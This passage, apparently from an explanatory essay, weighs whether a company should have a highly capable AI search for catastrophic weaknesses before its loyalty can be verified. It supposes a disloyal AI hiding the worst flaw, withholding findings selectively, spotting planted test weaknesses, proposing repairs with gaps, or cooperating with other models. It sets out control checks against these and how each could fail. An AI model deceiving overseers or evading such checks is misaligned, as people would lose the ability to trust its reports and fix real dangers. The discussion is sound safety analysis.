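The proposal assumes a trustworthy AI, but nobody can yet verify that a highly capable system is trustworthy. AI agents have acted outside their intended limits during tests, and Anthropic acknowledged in September that its pre-release checks had given it no warning of misbehavior this serious. A disloyal AI could report minor weaknesses and hide the worst one, or propose a repair that left a gap. Because its assigned job would be to study catastrophes, its dangerous work would look like its ordinary work. On this view, the search should be the last task people give such a system, after they have learned to check its loyalty.

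The usual reply is that an AI able to find ways to cause a catastrophe with few resources has that ability whether or not anyone asks it to search, and a supervised search at least shows people what it can find. If the company waits to search until it can prove that its system is loyal, it also loses some of its lead, and a less careful developer may build an equally able system before then.

Some checks don't require trusting the AI that does the search. A company can plant weaknesses it already knows about and see whether the AI reports them. If it plants 20, an AI that withholds a tenth of its findings at random has only about a 12% chance of reporting them all. But a clever AI could recognize the planted ones, or withhold only the one weakness it meant to use. People could also compare the results of several different models searching the same area, which would help unless the models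 shared the same motives or found a way to cooperate. The company can also have people or a separate, weaker model check each proposed repair, since this is often easier than finding the weakness.

The reply is most convincing for software, because commercial models already search for flaws and the official task gives a disloyal model few new abilities. It is much less convincing for biology, where a trusted searcher might get restricted data and laboratory access that a disloyal system couldn't easily obtain by itself.
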